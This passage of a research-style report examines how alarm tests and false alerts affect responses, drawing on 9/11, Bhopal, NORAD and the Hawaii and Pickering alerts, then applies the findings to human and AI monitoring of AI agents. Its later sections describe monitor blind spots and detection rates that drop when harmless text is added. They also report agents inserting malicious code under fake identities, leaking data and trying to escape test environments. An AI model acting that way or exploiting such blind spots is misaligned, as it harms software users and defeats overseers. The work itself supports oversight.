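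She is one person, and journalists tend to quote people with strong feelings. The director of the town's senior centre, by contrast, said the false alarms had left it better prepared and clearer about how to evacuate its most vulnerable members. For the centre, the first false alarm worked like an unannounced drill. Survey answers after the Hawaii missile alert were similarly split between people who said they could never trust the agency again and people who planned to be readier next time.

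When the operator installed a new siren system in Carnation, people in downtown buildings had to stop talking to hear it. A silent check of the radio link would not have detected this problem. A town that replaces loud tests with silent ones to avoid desensitising people may therefore not discover that they have trouble hearing the alarm.

### Alerts on phones

People can turn off many phone alerts, unlike sirens. American authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the system's first ten years, and agencies differ on what justifies one. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, told Nautilus that people who get too many alerts about missing persons might opt out and then miss one about a deadly tornado.

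People who switch off phone alerts can distort studies of a test's effects. If researchers ask people whether they received a national test alert, they will group those who opted out with those who had an old phone or no signal. If they later time responses to a real alert, they will miss the people most annoyed by earlier ones, and the rest may look as responsive as before. Counting the phones on which people switch off alerts in the week after a test would measure harm better than timing the responses of those who keep them on.

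National tests are rare, whereas alerts about missing people, floods and storms can arrive many times a year. A single test is therefore unlikely to make people opt out, unless it's their first alert and comes at a bad moment.

### Fire bells and drills

Organisations test their fire alarms at a fixed time each week, as Carnation does with its siren, so that people will treat a bell at any other time as real. A fixed time also means they don't have to send out a notice every week. But the people who left Carnation on a Tuesday had heard a voice say that the dam had failed, and an office bell comes with no explanation.

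What people are told during an alarm may affect their response more than the tests they have heard before. For *To Prevent 'Panic' in an Underground Emergency*, Proulx and Sime (1991) staged a series of evacuations at an underground railway station in Newcastle, England. Passengers took more than eight minutes to start moving when only a bell rang, but less than two when they heard the fullest spoken instructions over the loudspeakers. The passengers were the same sort of people with the same experience of bells, so the difference came mainly from what they were told.

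The experiment didn't compare passengers who had heard many bells with passengers who had heard few, so it didn't measure the effect of tests or false alarms. It did find that a bell alone delayed these passengers by at least six minutes. Weekly tests would have to desensitise people a great deal to cause as long a delay.

People spend much of such a delay finding out what is going on, which researchers call milling. This happened in both Hawaii and Carnation. Neighbours talked in their driveways, and Carnation's mayor, who was out of town, rang the town treasurer to ask whether the danger was real.

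Tests can do harm through milling, which a study of individuals would miss. If one in four people in an office had come to assume that every bell was a test, the others might look up, see colleagues still typing and sit down again. Milling can also speed up the response if a few people get up immediately. Seeing city employees leave convinced the director of Carnation's senior centre that the siren was not a test. This is a good argument for drills in which fire wardens practise leaving promptly and telling others to leave, even if most of the staff learn little from walking down the stairs.

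The time people take to leave in a drill is harder to interpret. In an announced drill, they may already have their coats on. In an unannounced one, some will guess that it's a drill and finish what they're doing, while others will hurry because the manager is watching. Emptying a building in four minutes every autumn shows that the stairs are wide enough and that people know where the exits are. But unless people believe the fire might be real, a drill can't show how long they would stay at their desks on an ordinary afternoon, after fifty weekly tests and with no manager timing them.

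## Accidents and false alerts in which tests and real alarms were confused

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct what people thought when a real alarm came, whereas a drill can't show whether people would believe one. Tapes, computer logs and official inquiries record two opposite mistakes. Some people mistake a real event for a test, which is called misattribution, and others mistake a test for a real event, which creates a false alarm.

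### A hijacking during an exercise

On 11 September 2001, the North American air defence command, NORAD, was several days into Vigilant Guardian, an exercise based on an imagined bomber attack from the former Soviet Union. At 8.14 that morning, American Airlines Flight 11 stopped responding to air traffic controllers in Boston. According to the 9/11 Commission, the controller heard a threatening voice on the radio just before 8.25 and realised the plane had been hijacked. The Boston controllers did not reach the military until almost 8.38. The person who answered at the air defence centre for the north-eastern United States asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". The caller said it was real, and the centre ordered two fighters in Massachusetts to battle stations.

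The colonel in command also wondered whether the report was part of the exercise, according to Aviation Week & Space Technology (2002). NORAD's commander later testified that adjusting to the real situation took about 30 seconds. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because it had brought in extra staff.

The timings support that conclusion. About 13 minutes passed between the controller recognising the hijacking and the call to the military, and another eight minutes before the fighters got the order to take off. Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center at 8.46, and the fighters were in the air at 8.53. Saving the whole 30 seconds would still have left them more than six minutes late. Nobody knew where to send them either, because the hijackers had turned off the plane's transponder.

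The exercise briefly appeared on the radar screens. A former member of the Commission's staff writes in oredigger61's *9-11*, a draft article based on the tapes, that no exercise messages reached the centre's operations floor as the attack began. But the simulated radar feed was still switched on, and it apparently started at about 9.30. The officer in charge swore and ordered staff to turn it off, which they did in less than ten seconds. Later that morning someone asked aloud, laughing, whether this was really not an exercise.

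The air defence staff were talking to someone who knew whether the alert was real, so they could resolve their doubt in seconds by asking, which is not possible with a fire bell.

### The siren at Bhopal

In December 1984, a leak of toxic gas from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to Smithsonian Magazine, employees did not react immediately because the siren for a dangerous leak sounded the same as the one for practice drills, which went off about 20 times a week.

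If that is right, workers heard about 1,000 drills a year, and experience would have given them almost no reason to believe the siren. But this is a magazine's retelling, not the finding of an inquiry, so it is weak evidence that the drills caused the delay. The siren also sounded late in the accident. A supervisor had already dismissed the leak as water and put off dealing with it until after a tea break, and the overflow tank was fuller than it should have been. It is unclear how much a faster reaction to the siren would have helped.

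Centre for Science and Environment's *The Bhopal Disaster* quotes Ramnarayan Jadav, a driver for the city, who was outside the plant when he began to feel the gas at around 11.30 pm. He heard no siren, and he waited at least another 45 minutes because similar amounts used to leak about once a week and the irritation always passed. He had become used to the gas rather than to an alarm, so fewer siren tests would not have made him leave sooner, though a siren at 11.30 might have.

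### Simulated missiles

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified documents, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war took off without him. An assistant woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, he was a minute from calling President Carter when the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

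The confusion evidently lasted only minutes, but Brzezinski believed that President Carter would have just three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Press reports at the time blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes the separate test centre built afterwards for $16 million so that engineers no longer had to test software on the computers used for missile warning.

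A different kind of test caused another false alert on 3 June 1980. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the command posts realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attack data differed between posts. Three days after the false alert, NORAD ran the system in the same way to find the fault. The false warning appeared again, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

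The second response shows that a recent false alarm need not weaken the next response when people have firm instructions. The duty officer at the bombers' headquarters had orders to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. After June, the officer was usually supposed to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors first. This made it less likely that crews would be alerted by mistake, but it would take some time in a real attack. NORAD also changed the line check so that it no longer looked like a warning. In later testimony, GAO blamed both the chip and "lax test procedures."

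Hart and Goldwater also worried that the command posts might not have been able to deal with a real attack if one had followed. The posts seemed confused even after they had recognised the data as false.

### A drill that became a missile alert

Four more recent tests set off public alarms:

| False alarm | Test or drill | How it reached the public | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Surprise missile drill at a shift change | An officer chose the real alert from a menu | 38 minutes |
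| Pickering, Ontario, January 2020 | Practice alert at a shift change | An officer used the live system by mistake | 108 minutes |
| Seabrook, New Hampshire, July 2022 | Twice-monthly siren check | A technician selected the wrong key | 47 minutes to the state's first press release |
| Millstone, Connecticut | Daily silent siren check | Upgraded software sounded the sirens | Sirens stopped after 3 minutes, but calls continued |

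Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, described to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, how the night supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency wanted to train the day shift at a difficult time, the change of shifts. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift and was not there to oversee it. At 8.05 am, the night supervisor rang the warning officers, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also included the sentence "this is not a drill".

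The officer at the alert terminal later said they had heard only the second phrase. They selected the real missile alert, and the software displayed a prompt to confirm that they wanted to send "this Alert", the same wording it used for tests.

*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, reproduces the drill's checklist. Staff only pretended to sound the sirens, but they used the actual alert software and had to pick the test message from a menu that also contained the real one. Unlike a control-room crew expecting an alarm, the day shift had no briefing to tell everyone which steps were real.

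Investigators disagreed about what the officer was thinking. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not rule out that the officer knew it was a drill and clicked on the wrong item. But Wiley noted that the officer had correctly remembered hearing "this is not a drill". The FCC's final report accepted that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Oliveira recorded colleagues' complaints that the officer had confused drills and real events at least twice before. All the other staff understood that it was an exercise.

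If the officer did believe the drill was a real attack, this is almost the opposite of desensitisation, because the agency had already practised the missile checklist successfully 26 times. We can't tell how many of those drills the officer had taken part in, because the agency kept poor training records.

Staff knew about the mistake within about a minute, when their own phones sounded the alert. Correcting it took much longer because nobody had prepared a message for a false alert. At about 8.12, they cancelled the alert, which stopped phones from receiving it again but did not send them a notice that it was false. The agency posted a correction on social media at about 8.20. The governor could not repeat it until 8.24 because he did not know his Twitter password. Officials also wrongly believed they had to consult the federal emergency agency before sending a correction to phones.

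Afterwards, Hawaii required two officers to approve every alert and test, wrote a correction message in advance, and asked for software that separated tests from real alerts more clearly. WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC also recommended that emergency workers stop saying "this is not a drill" during drills. People can't rely on the phrase to identify a real emergency if it is also used in drills.

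Wiley also criticised the number of surprise drills, since other agencies usually scheduled theirs, which makes confusion less likely but the practice less realistic.

### The same mistake in Ontario

Two years later, Ontario's emergency centre made a similar mistake, which the Government of Ontario investigated. A duty officer logged in to the live alert system at every shift change to check that it worked, logged out, and then sent a practice alert on a training system. On 12 January 2020, an officer thought they had switched to the training system and chose a ready-made message about the Pickering nuclear plant, which went out to the public at 7.23 am.

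The training and live systems used the same password, looked alike and could both be open at once. They shared message templates, and the training versions had no "exercise" label. The live system gave a final warning, but the officer continued past it. The officer had been in the job for about six weeks and was working a seventh day in a row.

The officer recognised the mistake immediately, but the public did not get a correction by the same route until 9.11. Supervisors were unsure whether or how to send a second alert. The agency had a written procedure for an alert sent in error, but nobody mentioned it that morning. Senior officials at first thought an unrelated loss of power at Pickering during the night might explain the alert, which added to the confusion.

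Worry about desensitising the public may also have prolonged the false alarm. Pelmorex, which runs the alert system, repeatedly advised against sending a second alert. It later argued that another intrusive alert would undermine public trust, and agency staff said the company was concerned about "alert fatigue". But people who believed there was an accident at a nuclear plant needed to know that there wasn't, and a correction is one of the few extra alerts that can restore trust.

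At least some recipients took the alert seriously. *Emergency Management Ontario (EMO) False Alert* (2020), a presentation by Canada's nuclear regulator (CNSC), reports that CNSC staff learned of the supposed emergency from the public alert and started responding immediately.

Trainees in Ontario had brought up the Hawaii alert two months before the Pickering false alert, but got no specific instructions on how to prevent a repeat. The province made changes only after Pickering. It introduced separate logins, labelled every test message, required two officers to carry out the check and adopted a procedure for correcting a false alert immediately.

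### Sirens at two nuclear plants

The alarm at the Seabrook nuclear plant went off at 10.51 on a July morning, with tens of thousands of people in the area. The plant's owner blamed routine testing, according to Associated Press' *Nuclear plant owner says false alarm happened during testing* (2022). The Concord Monitor, citing a state official who met the company, reports that a technician selected the wrong key, the system locked, and the technician couldn't stop the announcement. Nine of the 120 sirens broadcast a message telling people to leave the area and turn on their radios.

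Many people left. Police received hundreds of calls. The deputy police chief in nearby Hampton read on social media that the alarm was false but could not reach anyone to confirm it. The company took 19 minutes to notify the state's emergency agency, which took another 28 minutes to issue a press release. Some people did not receive the correction on their phones for about an hour and a half.

The state's emergency plan had no procedure for an accidental alarm, although more than 500 people had taken part in an exercise of the plan three months earlier. The exercise evidently didn't reveal the gap, perhaps because it simulated a real emergency. The state began writing a procedure after the false alarm.

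Seabrook had never had a false alarm before. Many people acted on a spoken message despite years of siren tests, as in Carnation's first false alarm.

The Day's *Millstone false alarm a learning experience for Groton* reports that a computer checked the Millstone sirens silently every morning at 7.30, but after a software upgrade the check sounded them in the town of Groton. So many residents called the town's dispatchers that the dispatchers struggled to make outgoing calls. They also couldn't reach the plant immediately because its offices weren't open yet.

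Silent checks spare people the noise of routine tests but don't remove the risk of a false alarm. Groton responded by arranging ways to reach the plant at any hour and listing news media to contact. Joe Sastre, the town's emergency director, thought the episode had been more useful than a drill planned six months ahead.

### The alarms that nobody counts

These cases include more tests mistaken for emergencies than emergencies mistaken for tests, but the first mistake may not be more common. Thousands of people notice when a test sets off a public alarm, but there is usually no record when someone takes a real alarm for a test and a colleague corrects them a few seconds later. We know about the question on 11 September because the centre taped its calls and the worst terrorist attack in American history followed.

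The cases also can't show how often either mistake happens. Imagine 1,000 sites that each have one real alarm a year. If staff take 1 per cent of these alarms for tests, and one in five of those ten mistakes leads to an inquiry, there will be two reports. There will also be two reports if staff take 10 per cent for tests and only one in fifty of those 100 mistakes leads to an inquiry, so a reader can't work out the rate of mistakes from the reports alone.

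Frequent testing at a site that responded slowly is only weak evidence that the tests caused the delay. If nine in ten sites run weekly tests and the tests do no harm, about nine in ten slow responses will still occur at sites with weekly tests. To detect harm, researchers would have to compare sites that test often with similar sites that test rarely, and measure the share of real alarms that people mistook for tests in each group. Calculating that share requires counting the alarms that people handled correctly too.

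In a partial count of Hawaii's drills, one of 27 runs of the checklist failed, a rate of 3.7 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 19 per cent. Even that range may be misleading, because investigators counted Hawaii's drills only after one had gone wrong and did not count drills at agencies that never sent a false alert.

Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual signals or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. That is about seven conferences a day, nearly all of them about nothing dangerous. Only four incidents led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, and simulated data caused one of them. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts, yet the bomber crews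 still started their engines promptly in June 1980. The figures don't include how many tests NORAD ran on its live computers, so they can't show how often a test produced a false warning.

Hindsight is also a problem, because people can explain almost any slow response afterwards by saying that those involved had got used to the alarm. They rarely investigate a prompt response to see whether frequent tests had helped. On 11 September, an exercise was in progress, two people wondered whether the hijacking was part of it, and the fighters took off too late. Without the recorded times, it would have been reasonable to blame the exercise for the delay, but most of the delay came before the military heard about the hijacking. The popular account of Bhopal rests on similar facts, but without timings that could show how long the workers hesitated or why.

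Officials also tend to assume that a false alert has done lasting damage. Less than four weeks after the Hawaii alert, Fowlkes (2018), head of the FCC's public safety bureau, told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that this cry of "wolf" had damaged the credibility of alerts. Fowlkes may well have been right, but offered no figures on how people had responded to alerts since.

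To estimate how often people confuse tests with real alarms, an organisation would have to log every alarm, whether it was a test, and what the first person to respond thought it was. Until June 1980, even NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen could say only that such messages might occur two or three times a year.

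## How far the evidence applies to AI monitoring and incident alerts

Some AI developers already count their alarms, which NORAD did not do until 1980. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published weekly figures in its risk report of February 2026. Its staff use Claude as an agent that writes code, runs commands and changes files over many steps with little supervision. Other AI models, called monitors, read records of the agent's work and flag suspicious actions to catch harmful behavior, such as sabotaging safety research.

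### Who reads the alerts

The monitors usually check an action after the agent has taken it, and people see only what the monitors pass on. In February, Anthropic's monitor covered more than 90 per cent of employees and checked at least a tenth of their agents' edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Further AI steps removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised the remaining flags. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full records a week, one for every 500 flags.

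Neither the monitors nor the staff had found an agent doing anything that would significantly advance sabotage, the worst hazard, so practically all the flags were false as warnings of sabotage.

In April, Anthropic's risk update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, described two monitors that each flagged about 1 per cent of the traffic they checked. Researchers read about 50 records a week. The system alerted them to several of the model's most dangerous actions. The monitors also flagged it when the model twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, but a later filter dropped those flags, so no researcher had the chance to respond.

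Other actions never produce a flag. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's account of the company's next report, one monitor checks 25 per cent of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the second category.

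In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the AI governance research group GovAI says it knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about this kind of monitoring. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees independently flag. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

In customers' conversations, software often acts before any person does. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), filters block prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks as they arrive. The company has also built a filter for agents under test. If an agent tries to break out of its test environment, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If that person takes an hour to respond, the investigation is delayed, but the agent has already stopped.

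People respond first when a coding assistant asks permission to run a command. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. The approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. But in its February report, Anthropic judged the check weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because reviews so rarely turn up anything malicious. This sounds much like the cry-wolf effect. Anthropic responded by approving safer actions automatically, so that users see fewer requests.

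### How quickly people have responded

Published response times come from single incidents. On the morning of 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. An agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and had created fake identities to get the code approved. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and stopped every test run within an hour.

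The agents' unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July, so most of the delay came before the alert, as it did on 11 September. Similarly, Anthropic shut off a misused access key within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the key had given contractors access to an unreleased model for about two weeks.

Alarms can also fail without anyone noticing, as they did at the Salem nuclear plant. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting switched off the filter that should have blocked dangerous biology questions from Anthropic's outside contractors. The same setting switched off the record of flagged messages, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic would probably have found the fault within days if it had sent a forbidden question through a contractor's account once a week and checked that the filter blocked it.

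*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes another weakness that could go unnoticed. A tester from the nonprofit METR, visiting Anthropic, found that changing one setting made the system misclassify agents' traffic, so a monitor was much less likely to check it. The case for functional tests at nuclear plants therefore applies strongly to AI monitoring, where software can check the results without taking anyone's attention.

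### Channels for reporting incidents

Governments are also starting to receive AI incident alerts. A California law signed in 2025 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

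In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from the two governments, which also planned further talks for November. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that when they announced the channel, neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or who would use it.

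Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Such a channel would carry few real messages, so tests could easily outnumber them, but that need not weaken the response to real ones. During the Cold War, operators in Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour by sending each other passages of text, often from literature, which were unlikely to be mistaken for a warning about missiles. A test in the format of a real AI incident report would be riskier. NORAD ran into this problem in 1980 with line checks that used the format of real attack warnings.

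Anthropic has described one-off tests of AI monitoring, not a regular programme. In one, staff slipped five staged attacks into a day's traffic, and four got past the filters that sort the monitor's flags. With only five cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 28 to 99 per cent. GovAI wants companies to report how many staged attacks human reviewers escalate and how long detection takes, which would test the people as well as the software.

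Nuclear regulation shows how a firmer schedule could look. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite American rules that require a reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay on active duty. Operators also take a test every year. The EU's AI Act calls for competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems but, as Gan and Gan point out, doesn't specify how they should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work.

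### People who review alerts and AI output

Security analysts, who look for attacks on computer networks, probably have the existing job most similar to monitoring AI. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them and considered 83 per cent false. Vectra sells products intended to reduce this burden. At one large organisation described in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts related to a real attack.

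Analysts learn to ignore types of alert that ordinary local activity explains. This is sensible, but it helps intruders whose behaviour looks like that activity. Researchers disagree about how much false alarms trouble analysts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites studies that link false alarms to burnout, but also one by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts did not see them as a main problem. As with the hospital questionnaires, such answers reveal more about how people feel than about how fast they act.

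A reviewer who works with AI may also make the opposite mistake of trusting it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer.

This may exaggerate how much professionals over-trust AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-trust was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like those in their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both US military cadets and members of the public were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice.

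But that experiment measured only whether people followed bad advice. In monitoring, the bigger danger is that the AI flags nothing and the reviewer assumes nothing is wrong. The students in the simulated plant learned to doubt a green light only from the detector's misses, and a reviewer may never find out about a miss.

Reviewers can also lose skill when AI does most of the checking. Gan and Gan describe a colonoscopy study in which doctors began using AI to find growths called adenomas. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, staged cases might help reviewers keep theirs, apart from any effect on alertness.

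Researchers can measure reviewers by planting errors in work they have already checked. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten in each. The researchers' first set of errors was far too easy to find. To make good errors, they sometimes had to delete information whose absence a careful reviewer would notice, instead of adding a mistake. The test didn't count false reports, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence could have scored well.

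Gan and Gan recommend planting errors for human reviewers too, and counting the reviewers' false reports. They warn that such a test measures only how well people find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Artificial targets made sonar operators more attentive, but neither work tested whether planted errors do the same for human reviewers.

### On-call engineers and authorised attacks

Software engineers take turns being on call, when an automatic message can wake them if a service fails. They have developed several kinds of drill. Google engineers take turns talking through an old outage as if it were happening, and the company has also run large exercises in which staff disable real systems. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours.

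When Chaos Monkey causes an alert, a server has stopped, so an engineer who investigates finds a real fault. This kind of test shouldn't cause distrust the way a false alarm does. AI developers could do something similar by switching off a monitor for ten minutes and seeing whether anyone notices, provided they pause the agents it watches.

Companies also hire people to attack their networks. Often only a few managers know about the attack, which makes it a blind test for the defenders. Those managers can step in if a defender is about to shut down an important system or call the police. Under TIBER-EU, a European scheme for testing banks and other financial firms, defenders learn about the test afterwards and review the attack in detail with the people who carried it out.

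If managers warn the defenders instead, the defenders expect the alarms and waste less time on them, but they could easily mistake a real intruder that week for part of the drill. It may be safer to keep the dates secret and give defenders someone to ask once they have reported an attack, as the air defence staff had on 11 September. These drills are common practice, but that isn't evidence that they make people faster.

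### Comparing the conditions

The earlier findings apply unevenly to people who review AI alerts.

| Condition | Closest earlier finding | How strongly it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Real events are rare | People miss more targets when targets are rare | Strongly, though the size of the effect is unknown |
| Tests lack labels | People blame a new alarm on a cause they already know | Moderately |
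| Feedback | Planted signals with feedback improve detection | Moderately |
| Workload | Busy people ignore more alarms | Strongly |
| The right response is clear | Firm instructions keep people responding | Strongly where such instructions exist |
| Someone knows the truth | Feedback on planted threats is always correct | Weakly |

If real attacks account for 0.01 per cent of alerts, they are a hundred times rarer than the 1-per-cent targets that laboratory searchers often missed. There is little reason to think the low-prevalence effect disappears at that level, but the laboratory results don't show how large it would be.

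After Anthropic found that its biology filter had been off, it scanned the old conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from people employed to test the safeguards. A reviewer who sees figures like these will reasonably suspect that the next alarming conversation is also a colleague's test. Nuclear operators make a similar mistake with nuisance alarms. But an AI reviewer can usually look up the account, so mistaking a real incident for a test may delay the response more often than it causes the incident to be missed.

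An employer can tell reviewers as soon as they miss a staged attack, as airports do with fake bombs. The sonar and baggage experiments gave this kind of feedback to people who were also watching a screen. The feedback only helps if the reviewer reads it. Office staff mostly closed the training page after a phishing test, so a link to an explanation would probably achieve less than a message that the reviewer must answer before continuing.

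**Workload.** Like busy nurses, AI reviewers have competing demands on their time. In the spring of 2026, faulty training tasks for Anthropic's models were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flagged tasks as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use. Too much work is a more plausible explanation for these mistakes than the rarity of faulty tasks, because the company found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks it was using. However, Anthropic didn't test whether workload was the cause.

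The right response to an alert is less clear in AI monitoring than in X-ray screening, where a screener who sees a bomb presses a button. When Anthropic's researchers find strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal chat system, and staff weigh several factors to decide how much effort to put into investigating. A staged attack can train someone to notice and report a problem, but the experiments with tones and X-rays provide little evidence about whether a manager would then stop an expensive training run. Firm orders kept the bomber crews responding after a false alert in 1980, and a developer could get some of the same protection by deciding in advance which alerts require it to stop an agent.

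Fake bombs are useful partly because the airport knows where they are, so it can tell when a screener misses one. If an agent makes a subtle error in a research project, reviewers may never learn about it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI research will tend to be ones that people don't spot. Reviewers might become very good at finding staged attacks while still missing these errors.

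### When an AI reads the alert first

An AI monitor that starts each record afresh has no memory of earlier false alarms, so it can't get used to them as a nurse might. A developer could run thousands of staged attacks through it without making it less responsive. But several other things could have an effect similar to habituation. The comparisons below with habituation and distrust are inferences from how these systems work, and no experiment here tested them.

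A monitor can miss an attack when the same record contains a lot of harmless activity. Anthropic's monitor caught 87 per cent of the attacks in one difficult staged set. It caught 63 per cent when about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless activity were added before each attack, and 32 per cent when the same amount was added both before and after. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic because in practice the monitor checks a long record many times. On another set of cases, doubling the harmless text to 400,000 tokens made no difference. The monitor also starts afresh with each record, whereas a person's habituation can last for days.

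People may make the whole system less responsive when they adjust its filters. Anthropic's second stage throws out 95 per cent of one monitor's flags, and staff regularly change its filters without checking whether it still catches as many attacks. Every filter that removes one kind of false alarm also removes alerts about any real attack that looks similar. The system could then miss real attacks, as people do under the cry-wolf effect, without anyone feeling tired or distrustful. Rerunning the same staged attacks after every change would show whether the system was catching fewer of them.

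An AI could also learn the habit from people. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system that imitates security analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts automatically. If those analysts had stopped looking carefully at one kind of alert, the system might copy their neglect and continue it after they left.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models instructed to do a narrow task leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise mention. This resembles an operator silencing an expected alarm and overlooking the one beside it. An AI may also rely too much on another tool's assurance that all is well. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates this possibility in models that look for security flaws. One remedy it tests comes from research on people, who rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it.

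### When the AI under test recognises the test

Unlike a bomb, an AI agent may behave differently in a test. If it can tell that an incident is staged, it may act more cautiously than it would in a real one, and the drill will then test the alarms on an easier or simply different problem.

The events of July 2026 suggest that the reverse can happen too. Some of Anthropic's models were told that their test environment was simulated, although it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic thinks that when the models found evidence of the connection, they may have interpreted it to fit what they had been told. If Anthropic is right, its models made the same mistake as a worker who takes a fire for a drill. AISI is similarly unsure how far its agents treated their actions as part of a fictional test. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You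 do not have internet access".

Developers can avoid part of the problem by inserting a finished record of an attack into the monitor's traffic, because the agent is no longer running and can't recognise the test. But someone still has to produce a realistic record. In Anthropic's April tests, one monitor flagged 96 per cent of one set of staged conversations but only 72 per cent of another, in which a model imitated a badly behaved model. The best attack designed by METR's tester got past a second monitor almost every time.

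Realism therefore seems to matter far more in AI monitoring than in airports, where unrealistic images inflated screeners' scores only slightly. Scores on staged attacks may be high only because the attacks were obvious.

### How many tests to give a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer gets 200 alerts a week, or 10,400 a year, and one of them is a real incident. The employer can add 0, 2 or 20 blind tests a week. Each test is a convincing staged incident that the reviewer should escalate.

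The tests barely change the chance that an alert is real. According to the probability formula for unlabelled tests, that chance falls from 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 10,504 with 2 tests a week and to 1 in 11,440 with 20. The alerts were already so unreliable that the reviewer had little trust in them to lose. But the share of alerts that the reviewer should escalate, which includes the tests, rises from 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 100 with 2 tests a week and to 1 in 11 with 20.

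The next table shows how this could affect a reviewer who adjusts fully to that share and considers a miss and a false escalation equally bad. It uses the standard signal detection model with a sensitivity (d′) of 3, close to the value in one of Gan and Gan's illustrations.

| Tests a week | Response threshold (β) | Chance of catching the real incident | False escalations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
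| 0 | 10,399 | 6% | Almost none |
| 2 | 99 | 49% | 13 |
| 20 | 10 | 77% | 122 |

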